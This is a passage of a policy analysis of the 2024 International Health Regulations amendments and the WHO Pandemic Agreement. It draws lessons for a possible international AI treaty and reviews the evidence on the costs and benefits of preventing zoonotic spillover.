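### The amendments of 2024

The United States started the process in January 2022, and 40 other countries joined it in proposing revisions, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) recounts. Governments eventually submitted more than 300 proposals. The talks came close to collapse over money, fairness and compliance, according to Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*. The Assembly adopted a much shorter package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting. These were the main changes:

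- The Director-General gained the higher "pandemic emergency" alarm.
- Equity and solidarity became guiding principles of the regulations.
- The WHO must help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency. Governments must support this work, within their own laws and resources.
- A financing mechanism will look for money and coordinate it. Developing countries had wanted a new fund.
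- Each country must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Until then it needed only an office to communicate with the WHO.
- A committee of member countries will help governments carry out the rules, but it can't punish them.

Governments rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency, even though the COVID-19 committee had complained that the only options were to declare an emergency or not. They also made few changes to the rules on travel restrictions. Phelan and Gostin regard this as a serious gap, because fear of restrictions can make countries slower to report outbreaks. Governments left access to pathogen samples and a coordinated approach to human and animal health for the Pandemic Agreement.

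Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they are expected to withdraw their rejections once that happens. The shorter timetable may have been a mistake for these seven.

The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, chiefly a fear that the WHO would interfere with national decisions. The amended text gives little support for this fear, since it still defines the WHO's emergency recommendations as "non-binding advice". The American rejection is the most striking, because the United States had proposed many of the changes and endorsed the result in 2024. It had a new President by the time it rejected them in July 2025. An opt-out rule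 works well on governments that are indifferent or slow, but a government determined to refuse can still opt out.

### From a special session to a vote

Work on the treaty began slightly earlier. On 1 December 2021 a special session of the Assembly set up a negotiating body, open to all members, and gave it until May 2024. The body missed that deadline and reported to the Assembly that it "did not reach consensus on the text". The NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) attributes this to political differences between developed and developing countries, above all over who should share pathogens, patents and manufacturing know-how, and on what terms. The Assembly gave the treaty negotiators another year on the same day it adopted the IHR amendments.

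In January 2025 the United States stopped taking part in the Pandemic Agreement negotiations. The remaining countries settled most of the text that April, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). They agreed first on the share of production that manufacturers would provide in a pandemic, and then on prevention. The last day's talks ran for more than 24 hours, but the countries still couldn't agree on technology transfer, which means sharing the knowledge a factory needs to make a vaccine or drug.

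According to *Building the Ship while Sailing* (Habibi and Phelan, 2025), some European countries wanted to call technology transfers "voluntary". Several developing countries feared that the word could weaken rights they already had, such as compulsory licensing, in which a government lets a local company make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. The compromise was a footnote that defines "mutually agreed" transfers as "willingly undertaken" and adds that the definition doesn't affect rights under other treaties. Negotiators agreed the full text on 16 April 2025, after thirteen formal rounds.

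Most members hoped to adopt the Pandemic Agreement without a vote. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, a sceptic of COVID-19 vaccines, instructed his delegation not to support it, arguing that it violated national sovereignty (TASR's *World Health Assembly Approves Pandemic Agreement, Slovakia Abstains*). Slovakia therefore demanded a vote in committee on 19 May. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, which came to 83. The committee voted 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions, including Slovakia, Russia, Italy, Israel, Iran and Poland (Chronicle.lu's *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025)). Another 46 countries were absent, according to the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement the next day.

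With the Pandemic Agreement, the WHO's members used their power to make treaties for only the second time. The first use produced the tobacco control convention of 2003.

### What the Agreement requires

The Pandemic Agreement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), has 35 articles. Many of its duties include wording that lets a government do less.

| Subject | What governments should do | Limit on the duty |
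|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Carry out plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including spread from animals and laboratory accidents | Subject to available resources |
| Publicly funded research | Adopt policies on grant conditions that help poorer countries obtain the resulting products | Each government chooses the conditions |
| Know-how | Promote its transfer to manufacturers in developing countries | Transfers must be "mutually agreed" |
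| Supply | Give priority to sharing products through a network that the WHO coordinates | "As appropriate" |
| National stockpiles | Avoid holding far more than the country is likely to need during a pandemic emergency | A recommendation ("should"), not a duty |
| Finance | Maintain or increase spending at home and seek more money for poorer countries | No minimum amount |

Prevention is more prominent in the Agreement than in the IHR, which for decades focused mainly on containing diseases that had already appeared. Article 4 covers the causes of new infections where people and animals meet, and mentions "prevention at source". It also covers detecting outbreaks, vaccinating children, clean water and hospital hygiene, so a government could concentrate on those and leave its farms and wildlife markets largely alone. The Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* objects that nothing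 in the Agreement obliges countries to tackle deforestation or intensive animal farming, which make it easier for viruses to reach people.

Article 22 addresses the fear that Fico expressed by ruling out any reading of the Agreement that would let the WHO order a country to ban travellers, require vaccinations or impose a lockdown. Governments can also leave the Agreement, on a year's notice, once they have been members for two years.

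The Pandemic Agreement has no enforcement mechanism in the usual sense. Member countries will report on their own progress, and a "non-punitive" body will consider the reports and make non-binding recommendations. Two countries that disagree about what the Agreement means can go to arbitration only if both consent. Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised the lack of both an enforcement mechanism and concrete funding obligations. Habibi and Phelan suspect that a shortage of money will do more harm than weak legal language, and the cuts to health aid since 2021 suggest they are right.

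### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The hardest part of the negotiations is pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Poorer countries have long complained that they hand over samples of dangerous viruses, companies elsewhere use them to develop vaccines, and rich countries buy up the supply. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Governments then spent four years negotiating a framework for sharing flu viruses. COVID-19 revived the complaint for diseases other than flu, because wealthy countries bought far more vaccine than they needed while much of Africa waited.

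Under the Agreement, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, manufacturers that join the system sign binding contracts with the WHO. During a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer aims to provide 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease as it makes them. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

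So a hypothetical company making 10 million doses a week would aim to set aside 2 million for the WHO, at least 1 million of them free. The WHO would distribute the 2 million doses according to health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. Manufacturers would also make annual payments, and the contracts could include training, joint research or licences for factories in developing countries.

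Some critics consider the share far too small. In 2024 the medical journal The Lancet called the 20 per cent proposal "shameful, unjust, and inequitable", as Human Rights Watch notes. Poorer countries could try to buy from the remaining 80 per cent, but in 2021 they were usually among the last to be supplied.

Governments have accepted the percentages but still disagree about when a user of the system takes on obligations. This is hard to settle because genetic sequences can be shared as computer files. Chinese scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days, without a sample from Wuhan. Open publication saved time and probably many lives, but it also left China with nothing to bargain with, as it would any country in the same position.

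Developing countries therefore want users to accept binding terms before they get the data. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would require this in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that a university laboratory doing early research shouldn't face the same terms as a company selling a vaccine. They warned that rigid contracts would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to get the data elsewhere.

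James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International thinks that access to pathogens is the wrong thing to trade. A widespread virus will turn up in many countries, so a manufacturer can usually find another source, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence a company used. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes that the obligations apply when a company asks a government to approve or buy its product. Pakistan, speaking for its region at the November talks, rejected the premise, arguing that finding a sequence "somewhere" is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

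Love is probably right that the leverage is weak. But his remedy is also difficult, because only the governments with the largest markets have real power over manufacturers, and they would have to use it on behalf of other countries. A small African country could threaten to refuse approval, but refusing would only keep out the vaccine it needs.

### A second missed deadline and two rival models

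When governments adopted the Agreement, they left the detailed PABS rules to an annex and gave a new working group a year to write it. The group did not finish in time. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks until its meeting in May 2027 and required the result to include legally binding contracts. It could hold a special session if negotiators agreed early, but Buder reports that diplomats thought this unlikely.

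In July 2026 negotiators were considering two detailed proposals. The Africa Group's "federated" model would leave samples and data with the countries or regions that supplied them. Before using the information, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or a regional centre and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The European Union's "hybrid" model would build on the laboratories and databases that scientists already use, putting them under common rules with several forms of access for different users.

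Both proposals include a network of laboratories that the WHO would coordinate, minimum standards for databases, and binding contracts. Both would give every sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so officials could see where the data came from and who passed it on. The main differences are whether users must register, whether they can download the raw data, and how early their obligations begin.

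The African model gives supplying countries a much stronger position, but scientists might have to deal with several regional centres in the first days of an outbreak, when delay does the most damage. The European model would be easier to join, but that would also let participants use it without giving much back.

The working group still had basic matters to settle in September, including which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, found the mood calm and the positions converging. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, while others were more worried about the time. That month, one of the Agreement's architects warned about the effect of further delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). On 2 November, Tedros told negotiators they didn't need "a perfect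 system for all time".

The ninth round ended on 13 November without a deal. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027.

Governments can't sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the Agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. The tobacco convention, which needed 40 ratifications, came into force about 21 months after it was adopted. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and the Pandemic Agreement then takes as long to come into force, it would start to apply in early 2029. The member countries would hold their first conference within a year after that, and wouldn't set up the body that reviews compliance until their second.

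### Success or postponement

Supporters see the Agreement as evidence that governments can still make binding law together. No country voted against it in 2025, even though the WHO was losing its largest donor, the United States, and health budgets were shrinking. The American health secretary urged other countries to abandon the organisation during the meeting that adopted the text. Habibi and Phelan point out that negotiators took a little over three years, compared with nearly a decade for the tobacco convention. They add that soft commitments can matter a great deal in practice. The tobacco convention also contains plenty of tentative language, and officials and campaigners have used the treaty to press for stronger controls.

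Critics reply that governments agreed in 2025 because they had put off the question that divided them most. Human Rights Watch welcomed the treaty as a foundation, but objected that the vote largely deferred dealing with the unequal distribution of vaccines, which had done so much harm during COVID-19. An article in Third World Resurgence argues that, apart from the unfinished annex, the Agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments. The WHO (2025) resolution also states that adoption leaves each country free to decide whether to join, so the 124 votes are a poor guide to how many will ratify.

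The critics have the better case so far, since negotiators have missed both the 2024 and the 2026 deadlines over much the same dispute. But postponing PABS in May 2025 may have been the only way to save the rest of the treaty.

The decision to hold back signatures until the annex is ready is harder to judge. It protects poorer countries, because rich governments can't join for the parts they like and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. But it also delays the duties on prevention and supply that governments have already agreed on. If a new coronavirus caused a pandemic emergency in early 2027, governments would be asked under the resolution to follow the Agreement voluntarily, and manufacturers would not yet owe the WHO any doses under the Agreement.

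## What an AI treaty could take from the health agreements

Governments negotiating an AI treaty could copy four features of the health agreements: rules that bind every country unless it objects, a general text with technical annexes, an exchange of access for benefits, and duties with no penalties for breaching them. The WHO's members chose these features for a hazard that can appear in any country. Frontier AI comes from a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, so the same features would work differently in an AI treaty.

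Researchers have already published several AI treaty proposals, often with nuclear agreements as the model. Lessons from the health talks are mostly inference.

### Rules that bind unless a country objects

The opt-out rule works for health because governments, when they accepted the WHO's constitution, gave it the power to adopt regulations that bind every member that doesn't opt out. That power covers only certain subjects, such as quarantine and the labelling of medicines. No organisation has a similar power over AI. The UN has a scientific panel that reviews research and a meeting called the Global Dialogue, but neither can make binding rules.

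Each government would therefore first have to ratify an ordinary treaty that creates an AI body and lets it adopt rules. Governments may be reluctant to give away so much power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, members of the executive council could veto the technical body's decisions. A veto would probably make the United States and China more willing to join, but either could then block a rule that nearly everyone else wanted.

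Judging from the health amendments, an opt-out rule would also achieve less for AI than it does for health. Each extra country that reports outbreaks closes a gap, because the next outbreak could start there. A rule on training frontier models would miss almost all of the training if it bound every country except the United States and China.

Other countries matter more once a model is in use. Their hospitals and banks may be the first to notice an AI failure, and a thief with stolen weights could rent computers to run the model almost anywhere. An opt-out rule would therefore suit incident reporting and checks on cloud customers much better than limits on development.

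### What belongs in an annex

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a threshold of computing power. Any such threshold can become outdated as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that first required the threshold amount would require only an eighth of it three years later, and a developer could reach it without falling under the rule.

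The numerical thresholds in an AI treaty should be easy to change. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its own thresholds as guesses and suggests that a real treaty might leave them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly leaves out the details of inspections, which each country agrees separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

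The health negotiators left the dispute over who gets what to the annex on pathogens, then made signature of the whole Pandemic Agreement wait for that annex. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by settling who gets what in the main text and leaving technical details, such as test methods, thresholds and reporting forms, to annexes that experts can revise. Countries could then sign while the first thresholds were still provisional.

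This division won't always be clear-cut. A threshold also determines which companies have to let inspectors in, and American negotiators would object to one that covered OpenAI but exempted a Chinese competitor with more efficient training methods.

### Trading warnings for defences

In the pathogen system, poorer countries have samples of new viruses that manufacturers want, and manufacturers have vaccines that those countries want. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly says that one can crudely view the Nagoya Protocol, an older treaty on genetic resources, as a payment for those resources.

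In AI, the same few companies hold both the information about a dangerous model and many of the best tools for defending against it. Kenya, for example, has no frontier model to report on, so it would have much less to offer OpenAI than Indonesia had to offer flu vaccine makers, who needed its virus samples.

The September 2026 call published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains both halves of a possible trade. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. But it doesn't make either depend on the other. By analogy with the pathogen system, a full trade might look like this (an inference, not a published proposal):

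| Party | Gives | Receives | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Early warning of dangerous abilities, incident reports, access for outside testers | One set of tests that many markets accept | Competitors could learn from the reports |
| The United States and China | Permission for their companies to share, export licences for chips | Reports from abroad about misuse of their models | Loss of a strategic advantage |
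| Other countries | Incident reports, market access, checks on their own data centres | Software repairs, security scans, use of models, computing power | Dependence on foreign companies |

OpenAI first warned about its model Astra weeks before releasing it. Under such a treaty, Kenya's cybersecurity agency, for example, could have used that time to send OpenAI a list of the software that the country's hospitals and banks depend on. OpenAI would have had Astra search the software for flaws and told the manufacturers what to fix. In return, Kenya would have reported any attacks that seemed to involve Astra and accepted the shared test results without demanding its own tests.

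In this example OpenAI keeps Astra on its own servers because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Flu vaccines don't carry this risk, since a country can't use them to attack another. A treaty that gave every member unrestricted use of a model like Astra would help some governments attack the countries the treaty was meant to protect from them.

Software repairs should be easier to share than vaccines, since copying software costs almost nothing and a dose can go to only one person. Computing power, however, is scarce, as vaccines were. If a hypothetical developer with a million AI chips had to reserve, say, 2 per cent of them during an emergency, it would lose the use of 20,000. Governments would probably argue over that percentage as they did over the share of vaccines.

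Researchers have also suggested sharing access through a common institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves poorly. The paper notes that companies may refuse to give deep access to their models, partly to stop others from imitating them.

### Secret models and few sellers

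Companies guard evidence about their models' abilities for the same reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

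If Anthropic withholds this much from the public after inviting the evaluators in, it is unlikely to send more to foreign governments. A treaty could have developers share only their conclusions: what the model can do, how confident they are, and what defenders should fix. But governments would then have to trust the developer, or an evaluator who had seen the rest.

The small number of developers would make monitoring easier for a treaty body, but it also gives each company a lot of bargaining power. If the maker of the strongest model refused to take part, nobody else could supply an equivalent, at least for a while.

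Other countries probably have the most leverage over AI developers as customers. James Love proposed that a vaccine company's obligations should begin when it asks a government to approve or buy its product. This might work better for AI, because a government can hardly refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, but most could manage for a few months without the newest chatbot. Developers also sell AI as a continuing service, so a regulator could withdraw approval if a developer stopped giving warnings. The European Union and Japan could together demand warnings on behalf of all countries, though smaller countries would then rely on their goodwill.

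Chips are another source of leverage. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls and treat advanced chips somewhat as the nuclear treaty treats weapons technology. The agreement could put pressure on a country that wanted to start its own frontier programme without proper regulation, but it would put much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

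### Duties without penalties

Governments find it hard to hide an outbreak for long, because infected people travel and foreign doctors notice. This makes the WHO's lack of penalties less damaging. A company, however, can keep a dangerous model inside a data centre for months without outsiders noticing.

Warnings can be useful without penalties, but limits on development would need independent checks. A government that restricted its own companies would want to know that its rival was doing the same, and the rival's own report would not be enough.

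The published drafts therefore go well beyond the health agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have auditors check models, security and company governance, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning training above a certain size would report its code, data and expected computing use to the technical body, and need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. To protect secrets, the body's staff could review the data in person at the developer's secure facility. This precaution may not overcome China's objection to outside access.

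An easier option might be a treaty that requires each government to pass its own reporting law and fine companies that break it. Governments already have the courts and police to enforce such a law, but they may be lenient with a company they regard as a national asset.

### Treaty texts that wait for a crisis

Even a well-designed treaty may have to wait for a crisis, as Wilkinson and colleagues argued in their March 2026 paper for Chatham House. They pointed to resistance from the United States and China, smaller powers that mostly want access to the technology, and regulators that lack the staff and computers to check what companies tell them. A crisis could weaken the people who would normally block a deal. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, governments agreed on safety conventions that the Cold War had held up.

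Chatham House sets three conditions for the ready-made treaty texts that it recommends:

1. Negotiators settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and agree in general terms how to handle compliance.
2. The text comes in separate parts that governments can match to the crisis and amend later.
3. Governments are ready to use existing enforcement bodies where possible.

An AI treaty could set "red lines", the kinds or levels of risk that governments agree are unacceptable, and a procedure to follow when one is crossed. If somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, governments would start sharing threat reports. Some existing organisations could prepare without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

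The response to Chernobyl is good evidence for preparing early. The International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before the explosion, and governments adopted a convention on early notification only five months after it. But the convention mainly required countries to tell each other about accidents, and it placed no limits on reactors.

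The pandemic treaty is a reason not to expect too much of a ready-made AI treaty, which could stall over the questions its drafters postpone. Chatham House suggests that drafters could leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments ratify the text. Governments postponed the question of who gets vaccines in much the same way, and they still haven't settled it, even though COVID-19 killed millions of people.

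Relying on a crisis is also dangerous. A small one might frighten people for a month and change nothing. A larger one could lead the United States and China to blame each other. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no later chance to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that governments that wait for a crisis without preparing may end up with badly designed rules. Drafting rules in advance is still worthwhile, but officials would be unwise to treat it as a substitute for whatever agreement they can reach now.

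### Negotiating time and AI progress

A slow treaty is a bigger problem for AI than for disease, because AI may change a great deal during the negotiations. The evaluator METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

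At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 3.6). For comparison, the last column of the table shows a much slower doubling time of one year.

| Process | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the notification convention | 5 | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| António Guterres's deadline for an AI framework | 12 | 10 times | 2 times |
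| Pandemic Agreement, from the start of the process to adoption | about 42 | about 3,000 times | 11 times |
| 2024 health amendments, from first proposal to entry into force | about 44 | about 4,800 times | 13 times |

The figures in the thousands are not forecasts, since a trend this steep may not last another four years. But time horizons have already grown quickly while the health negotiations continued. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, shortly before negotiators finished the text of the Pandemic Agreement. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the annex on pathogens was still unfinished.

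The trend has held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also didn't account for the bias that would arise if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which it may have done.

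A more serious objection is that these tests may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October.

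Even if the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubled only once a year, it could grow 11-fold in the time governments took to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to revise its technical rules within weeks or months. Governments had ten months to object to the health amendments, which would be too long for a change to a testing threshold.

### The Paris Call

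Governments reach non-binding agreements faster than binding ones. On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) came out that evening and is the nearest existing step to an international agreement of the kind described above.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. More leaders signed before the Bridgetown summit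 two weeks later.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories made several promises that resemble parts of the health system:

- They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and publish the results that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
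- Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.
- Governments and companies will work on rapid alerts about serious incidents.

The declaration also recognises the value of sharing early signs of serious harm, which California's reporting law largely leaves out. But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Nor does it offer poorer countries a trade like the one they won in the pathogen system. It mentions making test methods and results more accessible across regions, but doesn't promise computing power, models or software repairs.

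The Paris Call's most useful precedent may be that companies signed it alongside governments. An AI body could make contracts with developers, as the WHO will with vaccine manufacturers, even if the United States did not join. This would work unless the US government forbade developers to sign. The contracts could include the deadlines that the Paris Call lacks. For now, the signatories have agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information would help.

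## Preventing the hazard at its source

The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call did not promise to leave any model unbuilt. Some disease researchers see a similar gap in pandemic policy. They think governments put nearly all their effort into finding and treating new diseases in people, and very little into preventing them from reaching people.

### How a virus gets from an animal to a person

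Most pandemics began with spillover, the passage of a pathogen from an animal to a person. *Assessing Evidence to Guide Primary Prevention of Pathogen X* (Holmes, Plowright and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps required. An infected animal sheds the virus near people or livestock. Unless the virus spreads by direct contact, it may have to survive outside a body until somebody swallows or inhales it. It then has to multiply in human tissue. Blocking any required step prevents the infection.

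Viruses can spread from animals to people in ordinary circumstances, as Nipah did. In Malaysia in 1998, it emerged on a large pig farm at the edge of a forest, where mango trees surrounded the pigs. Fruit bats came for the mangoes, the pigs caught the virus from the bats, and people caught it from the pigs. In Bangladesh, people can catch Nipah from palm sap that bats have contaminated, and a bamboo skirt around the tree helps keep the bats off.

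The larger proposals fall under three headings:

- **Less deforestation.** People and livestock meet more wild animals along the edges of a forest, and clearing land in patches creates more edge. Brazil cut deforestation in the Amazon by 70 per cent between 2005 and 2012, and its soy harvest still grew.
- **Control of the wildlife trade.** Markets crowd together species that would never meet in the wild. In February 2020 China banned eating most wild land animals, but still allowed trade in them for fur, medicine, pets and research.
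- **Farm biosecurity.** Farmers keep wild animals away from livestock and stop infections from moving between herds. The H5N1 bird flu virus spread widely among dairy cattle even though officials had detected it, which Sharma and colleagues blame on poor biosecurity.

*Prevention of zoonotic spillover* (Markotter, Mettenleiter and colleagues, 2023) counts only action before spillover as prevention. Markotter and her colleagues belong to an expert panel that advises the WHO and three other international bodies. Public health officials also use "prevention" for stopping a small outbreak from growing, which the panel would rather call containment. Under the wider definition, a government can claim to be preventing pandemics while it pays only for laboratories and vaccines.

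Researchers complain about the imbalance in spending more often than they measure it. In Devex's *New team to tackle viral spillover for pandemic prevention*, Nigel Sizer, a member of a Lancet commission on spillover, describes a "massive imbalance", with almost all public health resources going to treatment, containment and vaccines. An April 2021 progress note from a G20 panel on pandemic finance covered only what to fund after a spillover. One network that enforces wildlife law across ten Southeast Asian countries had about $30,000 a year.

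Estimates of what governments ought to spend are less lopsided. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* compares $10.3–11.5 billion a year for prevention with $30.1 billion for managing pandemics, so prevention would get about a quarter of the total. The review presents this as a three-to-one cost advantage for prevention, but the two sums pay for different things. A country that prevented most spillovers would still need hospitals ready for the rest.

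Markotter and colleagues think politicians find it easier to pay for responding to a crisis than for preventing one, because nobody sees an outbreak that was prevented. Aaron Bernstein, a paediatrician at Harvard, told E&E News that relying on drugs and vaccines was like saying "Let's just adapt to climate change". The Pandemic Agreement contains duties on prevention, but they are loosely worded and not yet in force.

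### What prevention would cost

Dobson, Pimm and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention*, published the best-known estimate a few months into COVID-19.

| Measure | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| End the wild meat trade in China | $19.4 billion |
| Halve deforestation where spillover is most likely | $1.5–9.6 billion |
| Reduce spillover from livestock | $0.5–0.9 billion |
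| Monitor the wildlife trade | $0.25–0.75 billion |
| Detect and control outbreaks early | $0.2–0.3 billion |
| Search for unknown animal viruses | $0.1–0.3 billion |
| Total | $22–31 billion |

Ending China's wild meat trade accounts for 62 to 88 per cent of the total cost. The estimate for this item is close to the value of the country's whole wildlife farming industry, which employed some 15 million people. It may overstate the cost, since many workers would find other jobs and customers would buy other food. The other items on the list would cost $2.6 billion to $11.8 billion altogether.

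Dobson and colleagues then asked how much prevention would have to achieve to be worth the money:

annual cost of prevention = fall in the annual probability of a pandemic × damage from a pandemic

One analysis puts the damage from COVID-19 at $11.5 trillion. About half was lost output, and the rest came from valuing each of roughly 590,000 deaths at $10 million. At a cost of $30.7 billion a year, prevention pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of such a pandemic by 0.27 percentage points. The analysis assumes one such pandemic a century, or 1 per cent a year, so the risk would have to fall by about 27 per cent.

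Two years later, a team that included many of the same researchers used a century of outbreaks rather than a single outbreak in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022). They listed every new virus from animals that had killed at least ten people since 1918 and scaled the deaths to today's population, which gave an average of 3.3 million deaths a year. Valuing each life at between $107,000 and $6.4 million, they put the annual loss at $350 billion to $21 trillion, compared with about $20 billion for prevention.

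The average depends heavily on the influenza pandemic of 1918. Without it, expected deaths fall to 0.4 million a year and the lowest estimate of the loss falls to $40 billion. At that value, and leaving aside economic damage, prevention would have to halve the deaths to pay for itself, compared with a cut of about 6 per cent when 1918 is included.

Bernstein and colleagues also write that even a 1 per cent reduction in risk would be worth the cost. By their own figures, this is true only if a life is worth roughly $600,000 or more. They add $212 billion a year in lost income, but that figure applies the average loss from a pandemic to all 28 outbreaks since 1950, 13 of which killed fewer than a thousand people.

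### Doubts about the estimates

The sharpest critics are Bell, von Agris and colleagues, who are sceptical of the whole pandemic agenda in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025). Dobson and colleagues open by stating that two new viruses a year have spilled over for a century, but Bell and colleagues point out that the study cited for this counted viruses by when scientists discovered them. Better laboratories find more viruses whether or not more are reaching people. Bell and colleagues also doubt that the 1918 influenza pandemic is a fair guide to the present, since many victims probably died of bacterial infections that doctors can now treat.

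The evidence on deforestation is mixed. Bell and colleagues cite a review of 305 articles on land-use change, of which 57 per cent pointed to an increase in infectious disease, 10 per cent to a decrease and 30 per cent to a variable effect. Malaria can rise while loggers work at the edge of a forest, then decline once farms have replaced the trees.

The original calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. Each lower row in this table changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed.

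| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 27% |
| 4 million COVID-19 deaths (the toll by July 2021) | 7% |
| A pandemic like COVID-19 every 129 years (a study Bell and colleagues cite) | 34% |
| A 20 per cent chance of one every ten years (modelling that Sharma and colleagues cite) | 12% |

None of these figures shows that prevention would achieve the necessary reduction. Holmes and colleagues, who support prevention, acknowledge that nobody fully understands the conditions that allowed any past pandemic virus to spill over. Researchers know much more about viruses such as rabies and Lassa, which infect people often but spread poorly between them. It is unclear whether the same measures would stop a virus that spreads easily between people. Holmes and colleagues still recommend acting on the available evidence, partly because this would also protect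 people from the viruses that already infect them often.

The cheaper preventive measures seem reasonable. Spending a few hundred million dollars on safer farms would be a good bet even if it only slightly reduced the risk. Protecting forests costs more and has a less certain effect on disease, so the case for it probably has to include benefits to the climate and wildlife.

Bell and colleagues also stress that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory, though Sharma and colleagues think a wildlife market is the more likely source. If it did come from a laboratory, protecting forests would not have prevented the pandemic, but stricter rules for research might have.

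### What the source is for AI

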